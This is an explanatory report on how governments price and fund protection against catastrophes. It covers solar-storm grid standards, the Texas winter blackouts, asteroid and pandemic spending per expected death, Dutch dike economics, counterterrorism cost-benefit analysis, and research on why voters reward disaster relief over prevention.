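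The damage is even more uncertain than the probability. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a repeat of the 1859 solar storm could leave 20 million to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years, and cost $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. NERC concluded in 2012 that a voltage collapse was much more likely than the loss of many transformers. Such a collapse might resemble the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, mostly for less than two days, and cost about $6 billion. The table gives the expected annual loss in each case.

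| Chance over ten years | $6 billion blackout | $0.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 million | $1.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 12% | $76 million | $7.6 billion | $33 billion |

The dispute over probability changes the answer about sixfold, and the dispute over transformers changes it by a factor of 100 or more.

### The solar storm standard

In 2013 FERC ordered NERC to write rules for solar storms, and in 2016 it approved the planning standard TPL-007. The benchmark is a storm expected once in 100 years, which has about a 39% chance of happening in 50 years. Earthquake maps start from rarer shaking, with a 2% chance over the same period. The benchmark storm produces an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre in the far north, on ground that conducts poorly. Utilities scale this down for places further south and for ground that conducts better. At a magnetic latitude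 of 50 degrees, roughly that of New York, the multiplier is 0.3, which gives 2.4 volts per kilometre before the adjustment for the ground.

A utility must model the currents that the storm would drive through its transformers above 200 kilovolts, check whether the grid's voltage would hold, and study the heating of any transformer in which those currents would reach 75 amperes per phase. If the voltage would not hold, the utility must write a plan to fix the problem, with deadlines. It must repeat the study at least every five years.

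Most of the required work is engineering analysis, and a utility has to buy equipment only if its study finds a problem that it can't solve by changing how it runs the grid. Broader protection would cost more. Suppose the country fitted 2,000 of its largest transformers with devices that block ground currents, at $500,000 each including installation. The $1 billion total, spread over 40 years at a 3% discount rate, is about $43 million a year. If the chance of a severe storm is 2% per decade, this would be worthwhile if the storm would otherwise cost $600 billion and the devices prevented 4% of the loss, but not if the storm would cause only a $6 billion blackout.

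Critics told FERC that the benchmark was too weak. NERC had based it on about 20 years of Scandinavian measurements, which included no storm like that of 1859, and had averaged the electric field over a wide area, which reduced a local peak of about 20 volts per kilometre to 8. FERC approved the benchmark but told NERC to revise its use of averaging. NERC added a second test at 12 volts per kilometre, and since 2020 utilities have had to plan fixes for failures in that test too. USGS scientists have calculated once-a-century fields well above 8 volts per kilometre in parts of Maine, Minnesota and Virginia, where the rock conducts poorly, and far lower fields in most of the country. A single national benchmark with rough adjustments can therefore be too strict in one state and too lax in another.

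The strongest storm in two decades came in May 2024, at about −400 nT, and caused no major blackout. It was less than half as strong as the lowest common estimate for the 1859 storm, so it is weak evidence that the grid could withstand a storm of that size.

### Spare transformers

Spare transformers would limit the damage if others burned out, and would also help after an attack or an earthquake. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. Buyers have recently waited two to four years for one, partly because data centres and new power plants need them too. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The operator rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took almost a month.

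In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to plan a national transformer reserve. The department recommended in 2017 that the industry handle it instead. Utilities already had a sharing agreement from 2006, under which members must sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack. Some also pay subscriptions to Grid Assurance, a company that keeps transformers in warehouses. Each utility has a reason to buy fewer spares than the country needs, because much of the harm from a long blackout falls on people who are not its customers.

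### Texas in winter

Cold weather causes large blackouts more often than solar storms do. In February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down power stations and gas wells across Texas, and ERCOT cut off up to 4,000 megawatts of demand, affecting about 3.2 million customers. Investigators from FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners insulate and heat exposed pipes and instruments, and check them before every winter. They found that owners had largely failed to act on similar advice after a freeze in 1989. Texas passed a law that required reports on winter preparations but did not require upgrades, and NERC issued voluntary guidelines.

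A colder and longer freeze began in February 2021. ERCOT cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand in blackouts that lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The grid came within about four and a half minutes of a complete collapse, which could have taken weeks to repair. Federal investigators attributed 44% of the plant failures to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas. Of the failures from freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the plants were supposed to withstand.

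The state counted 246 deaths, and an analysis of excess deaths estimated about 700. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the damage at $80 billion to $130 billion, which is less than 1% of a year's American output. The storm caused hundreds of deaths rather than thousands, though a complete collapse of the grid would probably have been a catastrophe.

Surveys of ordinary outages are a poor guide to losses like these. Customers went without roughly 1 million megawatt-hours. At the survey's value for a 16-hour outage, $13,581 per megawatt-hour, this comes to $13.6 billion, only a tenth to a sixth of the estimated damage. Some of the damage came from the cold itself and would have happened with the power on, but the survey questions also covered only a weekday afternoon outage and left out burst pipes and days in a freezing house.

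Preparing for the cold would have been cheap by comparison. The Dallas Fed estimated that winterising all the state's gas-fired units would cost less than $100 million, and that winterising gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year. If a storm like the one in 2021 comes once in 50 years, the expected loss is at least $1.6 billion a year. Even at the top of the cost range, the work would pay for itself if it prevented about an eighth of that loss.

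Lawmakers and regulators acted within months of the disaster, a pattern political scientists have studied in other hazards. In June 2021 Texas required winter protection at power plants and at gas facilities the state considers critical to the power supply. Fines can reach $1 million a day, and ERCOT inspects the plants. The first federal cold-weather requirements took effect in 2023.

The stricter federal version, which took effect in October 2024, requires owners to design for the temperature that only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have fallen below. That is about 100 hours over 24 winters, and a single severe cold spell could account for most of them, so a plant that meets the standard might still fail in a freeze as bad as the one that prompted it. Plants recover the cost of complying through electricity prices. Texas also offers low-interest public loans for new gas plants, through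 a fund that voters approved in 2023.

The Texas grid has since come through several cold spells without ordering blackouts, including those of December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025. None was both as severe and as long as the 2021 freeze, and the state had added a lot of solar power and battery storage, so the winter rules do not explain all of the improvement. The eastern half of the country fared worse in December 2022, when more than 90,000 megawatts of generation failed at once. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered rotating blackouts for the first time in its history, and utilities in the Carolinas also ordered them.

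### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in a few seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without power. Neither country was short of electricity at the time, and Spain was exporting it. A one-day-in-ten-years test would have shown no problem, because it only compares capacity with demand.

The Spanish government's report, published in June 2025, attributed the blackout to excessive voltage. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further and caused others to disconnect. The report found that the grid operator had scheduled too few conventional plants able to control voltage, that several of those plants had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some generators had disconnected too early. An expert panel of European grid operators, which published its facts in October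 2025 and its final report in 2026, also described a cascade of rising voltage with several interacting causes. It was the first known blackout of this kind in Europe.

Operators restored almost all supply by the next morning, and officials linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the blackout. Spain's regulator soon approved a rule letting wind and solar plants help control voltage, which the industry had sought for years. The government also issued an emergency decree to strengthen the grid, but parliament voted it down in July.

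### The federal grants

American taxpayers pay for some grid protection directly. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $10.5 billion for the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships programme. The Department of Energy announced up to $3.46 billion in awards in October 2023 and about $4.2 billion in 2024, for work such as strengthening lines against storms and building local backup grids. Recipients must at least match the government's money. The programme also funds work that lets the grid carry more electricity, so not all of the $10.5 billion is for disaster protection.

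The Trump administration began reviewing the Department of Energy's grants one by one in May 2025. That October it cancelled 321 awards for 223 energy projects of all kinds, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*. Three grid resilience grants were among the largest cancelled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. One was a $630.6 million grant to upgrade more than 100 miles of power lines in California.

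When the Department of Energy cancelled the grants, it said it had evaluated each award, and it later denied any political motive. But in a July 2026 court filing, it conceded that the cancellations were "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" (Walton, 2026, *Trump’s ‘vindictive’ use of energy, other grants sparks backlash*). A month earlier, a judge overturned the cancellation of 11 clean energy projects worth $82.1 million (DiGangi, 2026, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*).

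Delays have held up more money than cancellations. St. John's *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants* cites an estimate by Emlyn Bottomley, a consultant and former Labor Department official, that $9.1 billion of the roughly $11.4 billion committed to grid projects was stalled or on a shortened schedule. Bottomley counted only $400 million as cancelled outright. That figure must leave out some of the announced terminations, since the California grant alone was larger. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April 2026 that more than 80% of grant holders had heard that they could go ahead, some with changes. In May the department agreed to honour a $464 million grant for power lines in the upper Midwest.

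Some of the remaining money has gone to increasing transmission capacity instead. In September 2026 the Department of Energy chose 31 projects to receive $1.9 billion, with recipients contributing another $3.35 billion, according to *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026). Utilities will rebuild or rewire more than 1,500 miles of lines and install equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. The department expects this to free up 23 gigawatts of capacity. The added capacity helps with growing demand and ordinary shortages but does little to protect transformers from a solar storm.

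A separate programme gives money to states, territories and tribes by formula. The Department of Energy added about $967 million to it in October, according to *Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid* (2026). Recipients can spend the money on preventing outages or meeting growth in demand.

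## Comparisons across risks: what spending implies a life is worth

American agencies budget separately for asteroids, pandemics, earthquakes and blackouts, but two measures allow comparisons between these hazards. Spending per expected death is the yearly spending on a hazard divided by the average number of deaths it causes per year, and it shows how much attention the hazard gets. The implied cost per life is the same spending divided by the number of deaths it prevents, and it shows value for money. High spending per expected death may still be good value, because the money may prevent many deaths.

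### Four risks in one table

The table includes only American deaths and American money. It covers catastrophes that would kill thousands of people, except that the low figure for the grid comes from the 2021 Texas freeze, which killed hundreds.

| Risk | Chance | Expected deaths a year | Public spending a year | Mandated private cost a year | Public spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
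| Asteroid impact | 0.33% to 0.5% per century (140 m) | 3.8 | $297 million | None | $78 million |
| Pandemic on Covid's scale | 1% to 3.3% per year | 12,000 to 40,000 | $3.7 billion | Small | $93,000 to $308,000 |
| Great earthquake | 7% to 15% in 50 years (Cascadia) | 36 to 62 | $150 million | $3 billion to $6 billion | $2.4 million to $4.2 million |
| Long grid failure | 2% to 12% per decade (severe solar storm) | 5 to 140 | $2.1 billion | At least $85 million | $15 million to $420 million |

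In the pandemic row, a 1% annual chance of another Covid means 12,000 expected American deaths a year. Dividing ASPR's 2026 budget of $3.7 billion by 12,000 gives $308,000 per expected death. At Metabiota's highest estimate, a 3.3% annual chance, expected deaths rise to 39,600 and spending per expected death falls to $93,000. Some of ASPR's budget is for other threats, but NIH and the CDC also spend money on pandemics. Even if those two agencies together spent three times ASPR's whole budget on pandemics, the result would be at most $1.2 million per expected death, still the lowest in the table.

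The other rows need more assumptions. The asteroid figure is the American share of the 91 deaths a year that the National Research Council estimated for the whole world. The earthquake figure is the sum for the Cascadia earthquake, a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes, and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault. USGS estimated that the San Andreas earthquake would kill about 1,800 people, and earthquakes of that size have struck there about every 150 years. The $150 million is roughly what the four agencies in the federal earthquake programme spend, mostly on research and monitoring. The private cost is based on the assumptions that $300 billion of building a year is done where earthquake rules matter and that the rules add 1% to 2% to its cost.

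For the grid, the low estimate of deaths assumes a Texas freeze that kills 246 people once every 50 years. The high estimate uses the larger figure of 700 deaths from the freeze and adds a 12% chance per decade of a solar storm that kills 10,000 people. The solar storm toll is only illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate. The public spending is the $10.5 billion federal grid programme spread over five years, although some of it pays for ordinary capacity and much of it has been held up.

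Public spending per expected American death is about 250 times as high for asteroids as for pandemics. When deaths in every country are counted, it is still at least 60 times as high, at $3.3 million per expected death for asteroids and between $28,000 and $53,000 for pandemics.

Earthquakes look neglected beside asteroids when only public spending is counted, but adding the private cost of meeting building codes raises the total to between $50 million and $170 million per expected death. The ratio is high partly because the codes prevent collapses and so lower the number of expected deaths, which means that successful protection makes a hazard look overfunded.

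### Value for money

The next table compares what a dollar buys, using one measure for each hazard. For asteroids, it values each death prevented at $6 million, about what the EPA used in 2003, when NASA's team did its study. For Texas, it assumes that winter protection at gas wells costs $200 million a year, the top of the estimated range, and prevents half the expected loss.

| Measure | Benefit per $1 | Benefit per $1 on less favourable assumptions |
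|---|---|---|
| Survey for 140-metre asteroids | $40 | $4, if the survey prevents a tenth as many deaths |
| Vaccine factories built in advance | $5 | $3, at a 7% discount rate |
| Earthquake codes for new buildings | $12 | About $1, in Memphis |
| Winter protection at Texas gas wells | $4 | $1, if it prevents an eighth of the loss |

On the main assumptions, the four benefit-cost ratios are within a factor of ten of each other, while spending per expected death differs by a factor of hundreds. The ratios are also in line with those for ordinary disaster protection, for which *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review of decades of studies that found a median of about 4.

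A government that wanted to save the most lives would put its next dollar into whichever programme would prevent the most harm with it, even if that left spending per expected death unequal. Asteroids get the most spending per expected death of the four risks, but the survey was still a bargain because astronomers could remove most of the risk for a few hundred million dollars. Pandemics get the least, and building vaccine factories would also pass a benefit-cost test, so pandemics are the clearest case for more money.

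### Five hundred life-saving measures

Economists had found large differences in what ordinary safety measures cost per life saved long before anyone made such comparisons for catastrophes. In *A Review of the Record* (1986), Morrall, then at the Office of Management and Budget, compared 44 federal health and safety rules. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues gathered published estimates for 587 American measures, including vaccinations, seat belts, fire safety and limits on toxic chemicals, adjusted them to a common method, and calculated the cost per year of life saved.

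The last column converts the figures between lives and life-years, assuming that a prevented death saves 40 years of life, which count as about 17 years after discounting at 5%.

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year | Approximate cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | $330,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 | $820,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 | $48 million |
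| All 587 measures | $42,000 | $720,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. In a follow-up study of 185 measures with national data, Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures would save another 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less a year. Graham, who later issued Circular A-4, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

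The law professor Lisa Heinzerling challenged that conclusion in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She traced the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study and found that the EPA had put only 11 into effect. The agency had rejected or never proposed most of the others, and a court had overturned 21 bans on asbestos products. The EPA had never proposed the most expensive item on the longer list, control of chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year. Since most of the measures were not in effect, there was no spending on them to move to vaccinations.

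Tengs replied that the follow-up study had assumed no spending on 20 of the 185 measures. For others that the EPA had never required, experts had judged that some firms were already taking them voluntarily. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would choose to spend so much on controls that mostly benefited other people. In a later rejoinder, Heinzerling acknowledged that the charge of moving nonexistent money had been little more than speculation when first made, because Tengs and Graham had not supplied their data. Heinzerling also objected that the studies ignored benefits other than lives saved, such as cleaner rivers, and sometimes counted several estimates of the same measure separately.

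The criticism undermines the figure of 60,200 more than it does the spread in costs. The 587 estimates describe options for saving lives, which do vary enormously in cost, but they are poor evidence of what governments actually buy. If the EPA rejected most of the very expensive controls, the high median for toxic substances partly reflects bad investments that regulators screened out. Calculations for catastrophes therefore have to start from money that governments or firms actually spend.

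### Counterterrorism

American spending on counterterrorism is at the opposite extreme from spending on pandemics. Most terrorist attacks are far too small to count as catastrophes, though the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. By the end of that decade, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks.

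The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated how many attacks the extra money would have to prevent to pay for itself. The benefit of a security measure is the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of that risk the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed).

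In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) assumed that the spending removed 45% of the risk. If each attack costs $100 million, the spending breaks even at $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. The table uses the 50% assumption from Mueller and Stewart's *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014).

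| Type of attack | Loss | Attacks needed without any security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

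They then counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States in the 12 years after the 2001 attacks. Those terrorists killed 19 people, and few of the failed plots looked capable of causing $500 million in damage.

The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research organisation where Mueller is a fellow, reached a similar result by counting lives. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had suggested a value of about $15 million for a life lost to terrorism, around twice the usual figure at the time. At that value, the $72 billion the federal government spent on counterterrorism in 2016 would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. Islamist, far-right and racist terrorists together had killed 12 or 13 people a year since the 2001 attacks. The spending was therefore more than $5 billion per expected death, about 18,000 times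 the figure for pandemics. Including the victims of 2001 and averaging over 25 years lowers it to roughly $540 million.

Some programmes within the total do much better. Assuming it removes 90% of the risk, the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget pays for itself if it prevents one attack on the scale of 2001 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart also thought hardened cockpit doors were worth their cost. They judged that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI programme, hardly reduced the risk.

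The formula includes deterrence, since a deterred attack counts as one prevented. Critics reply that the sums leave it out because nobody can count the attacks that people never tried. The number of attacks there would have been is hard to estimate, because arrests and failed plots provide no evidence about people who gave up early. Mueller and Stewart answer that a determined attacker could always choose an unguarded target, and that few plots appeared in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. These points make a large number of deterred attackers unlikely but don't rule it out.

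Researchers have since tried to estimate deterrence directly. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method that divides the benefit of a security measure into fewer attempted attacks, fewer successful ones and less damage from those that succeed. Its developers applied it to protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. But the estimated chance of an attack still depends on people's judgment of how far attackers would change their plans.

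A stronger objection is that the $200 billion estimate for the 2001 attacks includes lost business and travel but not the wars that followed, which cost trillions. If an attack and the reaction to it cost $5 trillion, preventing one every 33 years would justify the whole increase in spending. One attack of that kind has happened in the past 25 years. Mueller and Stewart point out that the United States paid for both the security and the wars, so the security spending did not replace the wars. This weakens the objection for that decade, but security spending could still prevent a future war by preventing the attack that would start it.

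A 2011 Cato Institute commentary accepts that defences against terrorism may also provide a sense of justice, which is hard to price, but argues that people need a cost-benefit calculation to see how much extra they are paying for it. The Department of Homeland Security had seldom done one. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that the department's methods for analysing natural disaster risks were close to the state of the art, but that it had no adequate methods for terrorism. When the Government Accountability Office asked for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department replied that the study would burden its resources.

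### Dutch flood defence

The Netherlands has come closest to setting protection by formula. On 1 February 1953, a storm flood broke through dikes in the southwest and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig published the answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

The simplest version needs five quantities: the present yearly chance of a flood (*p*), the value of everything behind the dike (*V*), the cost of raising the dike by one metre (*k*), the interest rate minus the growth of national wealth (*r*), and the rate at which the chance of a flood falls as the dike gets higher (*a*). In tide records, the chance of a tide reaching a given height halved with about every 25 centimetres of extra height, so raising the dike by *X* metres multiplies the chance of a flood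 by e^(−*aX*).

The expected loss each year is *pV*e^(−*aX*). A fund large enough to cover that loss forever would need *pV*e^(−*aX*)/*r*. Adding the cost of building gives

total cost = fixed cost + *kX* + *pV*e^(−*aX*)/*r*.

The total is lowest when the last bit of height costs exactly as much as the flood losses it prevents, so

*k* = *apV*e^(−*aX*)/*r*, and *X* = (1/*a*) × ln(*apV*/(*rk*)).

The best yearly chance of a flood is then *rk*/(*aV*). If the value behind the dike doubles, the chance should halve.

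Van Dantzig's cautious figures were a 0.38% yearly chance of a flood at the existing height of 4.25 metres, 10 billion guilders at risk behind the dike, a cost of 42 million guilders for each metre added, *a* = 2.6 and *r* = 2%. With these figures, *X* = 1.83 metres, which means a dike of about 6.1 metres and a flood about once in 31,000 years. The full model also allowed for land sinking into the sea and doubled the loss to cover "ideal values", harms such as deaths that have no market price. Combining the most pessimistic choices gave 6.73 metres, but van Dantzig judged about 6 metres safe enough.

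The mathematicians had reliable tide records only from 1888, so they had to extrapolate far beyond the observed tides, as physicists do for solar storms. Errors in the extrapolation matter less for dikes because the best height depends on the logarithm of the flood probability. If the true chance of a flood were twice as high, the best dike would be only 27 centimetres higher.

The government chose a weaker standard for the central provinces, a flood level with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, or 0.5% over 50 years. Parliament wrote standards of this kind into law in 1996. Economists later found a flaw in the original solution, which kept the chance of flooding the same after every round of dike building. According to CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), a government should instead keep the expected yearly loss within fixed limits, so the chance of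 a flood has to fall as the country grows richer. At 2% growth, wealth doubles in about 35 years, so the chance would need to halve in that time.

In 2008, a government committee proposed making every flood protection standard ten times stricter. Kind (2014) used an improved model to calculate the efficient standard for each area enclosed by dikes. It found that the committee's proposal would not be worth the cost everywhere, but that stricter standards along the large rivers would be.

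Since 2017 Dutch law has combined economic calculations of this kind with a limit on individual risk. According to the government's Delta Programme, by 2050 nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Places where a flood would kill many people or destroy vital infrastructure get more protection. If 10 million people lived at the limit, floods would kill an average of 100 of them a year. Mueller and Stewart use the same 1-in-100,000 threshold for an unacceptable risk, and put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist at about 1 in 3.5 million.

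The formula determines how much protection the law requires, but the money still comes through yearly budgets. The Delta Programme expects its measures to cost about €38 billion (±€4 billion) between 2015 and 2050 and its budget to total about €29 billion, an average of €0.8 billion a year. That leaves a shortfall of about €9 billion, up from an earlier estimate of €3.4 billion, mainly because of dike upgrades. The budget would still cover about three-quarters of the expected cost, a far larger share than Congress initially funded for NASA's asteroid survey.

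The Netherlands spends much more on water as a whole. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (DutchNews, September 2026) reported that flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation cost just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP. The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for at least 2%. The argument rested partly on that summer's low rivers and on salt water creeping into farmland, so the extra money would not all go on preventing floods.

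### Official lists of risks

Governments also publish lists that rank different kinds of hazard, which could help them move money towards the largest. The British government's National Risk Register sorts dozens of risks by likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition has five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. These cover a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards but a two-year period for deliberate attacks. A risk in the 1% to 5% band has a yearly chance of 0.2% to 1% if it is a natural hazard, and 0.5% to 2.5% if it is an attack.

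Officials put a pandemic in the 5% to 25% band, or about 1% to 5.6% a year, which fits researchers' estimates from past epidemics. They gave it the highest impact rating, which covers any event with more than 1,000 deaths. The pandemic scenario involved up to 840,000 deaths, so it can get the same score as a disaster with 1,500.

The risk register does not list spending, and the available figures suggest that spending does not match the register's bands. Even at the lowest likelihood in its band, the pandemic scenario implies about 8,600 expected deaths a year. Preventing them would be worth about £17 billion a year at the British value of about £2 million per life. The government's largest recent commitment, the biosecurity centre at Weybridge, totals £1 billion. England's flood defences, against a hazard that officials rate as less severe, had a budget of £5.2 billion for the six years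 to 2027. Floods happen often enough for engineers to estimate the damage each scheme prevents, and officials use those estimates to choose projects. The register does not link hazards to particular projects in this way. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the government had no complete figure for its spending on resilience to extreme weather, so officials could not have checked whether spending matched the bands.

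The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act covers human extinction and events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), which are much larger than most of the events in the four-risk table. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of the risks of such events over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment and published it that October, covering pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and artificial intelligence.

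The Act asked for assessment and planning, and Congress would have had to fund any new protection separately. Later budgets show no sign that the assessment changed them. Within seven months of the assessment's publication, the White House had proposed cuts to ASPR and to NASA's smaller asteroid searches, and FEMA had announced the end of its BRIC grants. Congress rejected the ASPR cut and instead raised the agency's funding by 1.8%, which was less than inflation. Funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope rose, following a construction schedule that NASA had set before RAND began its work.

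## Studies of voters and legislators: why money follows disasters

In March 2020, after Covid had arrived, Congress gave the national medical stockpile about 23 times its regular yearly budget. Texas made power plants prepare for cold weather only after the 2021 freeze, ten years after federal investigators had recommended it. Political scientists have tried to explain this pattern by studying how voters treat the officials who spend the money. Most of their evidence comes from floods, storms and droughts, which are far smaller than catastrophes but happen often enough for researchers to compare thousands of places.

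### Relief wins votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched federal spending records with disaster damage and presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to households and debris removal. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The table gives spending in the three years before each election, in 2008 prices.

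| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per $1 of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

These figures leave out a programme of grants to fire departments that grew after the attacks of September 2001, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Including it raises preparedness spending for 2004 to $3.55 a person, or 5 cents per dollar of relief.

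Healy and Malhotra measured how relief and preparedness spending affected votes by comparing each county with itself in other elections, controlling for the national result, local disaster damage and the previous vote for the president's party. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, that is about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

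They then tested several possible reasons why preparedness spending won no votes. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won none either, which suggests that voters were not simply crediting the wrong president for slow projects. Larger projects did no better, which counts against the idea that voters notice only large ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and relief spent on public repairs and debris removal had no effect. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters dislike preparedness spending or just like receiving cheques.

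The same effect appeared in Germany. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded, killing 21 people and causing more than €15 billion in damage. A federal election was about a month away, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats expected to lose it. The government sent 45,000 soldiers, began paying affected households within days and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, by Bechtel and Hainmueller, compared the 29 flooded electoral districts with the other 270. The Social Democrats' vote share had moved in parallel in the two groups between 1994 and 1998. In 2002 it rose by about 7 percentage points more in the flooded districts, and the governing coalition kept its majority by four seats.

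About a quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election, and by 2009 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Each extra vote cost a little over €60,000. Bechtel and Hainmueller did not study preparedness, but their result implies a stronger incentive to concentrate on relief, because a politician can benefit from it in two elections. Relief spending does not always win votes. The US government paid out more than $94.8 billion after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the chaotic first response.

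### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country loses by spending so little on preparedness. They compared each county's disaster damage with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two presidential terms, allowing for earlier damage and relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending went with 0.105% less damage in the next term. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two terms, and damage averaged $47.0 billion in the three years before an election, so

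damage prevented per dollar = (0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) = $7.37.

A levee keeps working after one term, but it wears out, and later benefits are worth less. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which together divide the benefit by about 1.47 every four years. The benefits in later terms are then worth about $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of roughly $15. At the 7% interest rate in the restored Circular A-4, the total is about $11.

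The $7.37 estimate has a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13 for a single term, so preparedness probably paid for itself, but the exact figure is unreliable. The method also tends to overstate the benefit. Most counties received no preparedness money, so Healy and Malhotra added $1 a person to every county's spending before taking logarithms. A 1% rise in actual spending therefore raises their measure by less than 1%. A rough correction at the average level of spending lowers the estimate to about $5.

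The figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund. Officials probably chose the most useful ones first, so the next project might save less. Other differences between counties could explain part of the lower damage, because the money was not given out at random. The data also leave out deaths and cover 20 years of mostly ordinary disasters, so they give little guide to the return on preparing for a great earthquake or a pandemic.

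### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters "myopic". Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters still get too little prevention. In the model, voters do not know politicians' motives.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two politicians in ten would profit from a contract for flood defences and always build them. The other eight are honest and build only when their town needs protection, which is half the time, so on average four of them build. Two of the six who build are then self-interested. A voter who cannot tell whether the town needed defences can be sure that a politician who builds none is honest, but should raise the estimated chance that one who builds is self-interested from 20% to 33%.

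In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters who want honest officials have a reason to vote against anyone who builds disaster protection, because they suspect that builders are self-interested. Honest politicians who want to be re-elected therefore don't build, even in towns that need protection. Nearly everyone who still wants to build is then self-interested, so the voters' suspicion is correct. Most self-interested politicians also hold back to keep their jobs. Voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than voters' interests require, but they re-elect them at very high rates anyway and would punish any who spent more.

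Voters might lose the suspicion if they could see that the protection had worked, but they often can't. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes how the public may conclude that officials overreacted when they prevent a disaster, because the harm never appears.

Talbot Andrews, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, and colleagues at Stony Brook University used real money to test how leaders' motives affect citizens' trust and contributions. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes the experiment, in which thirty students in groups of five played citizens and leaders facing simulated disasters. Leaders knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders could profit from the excess, citizens trusted them less and contributed less. Andrews suggested that governments could reduce suspicion by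 committing the money to specific plans in advance.

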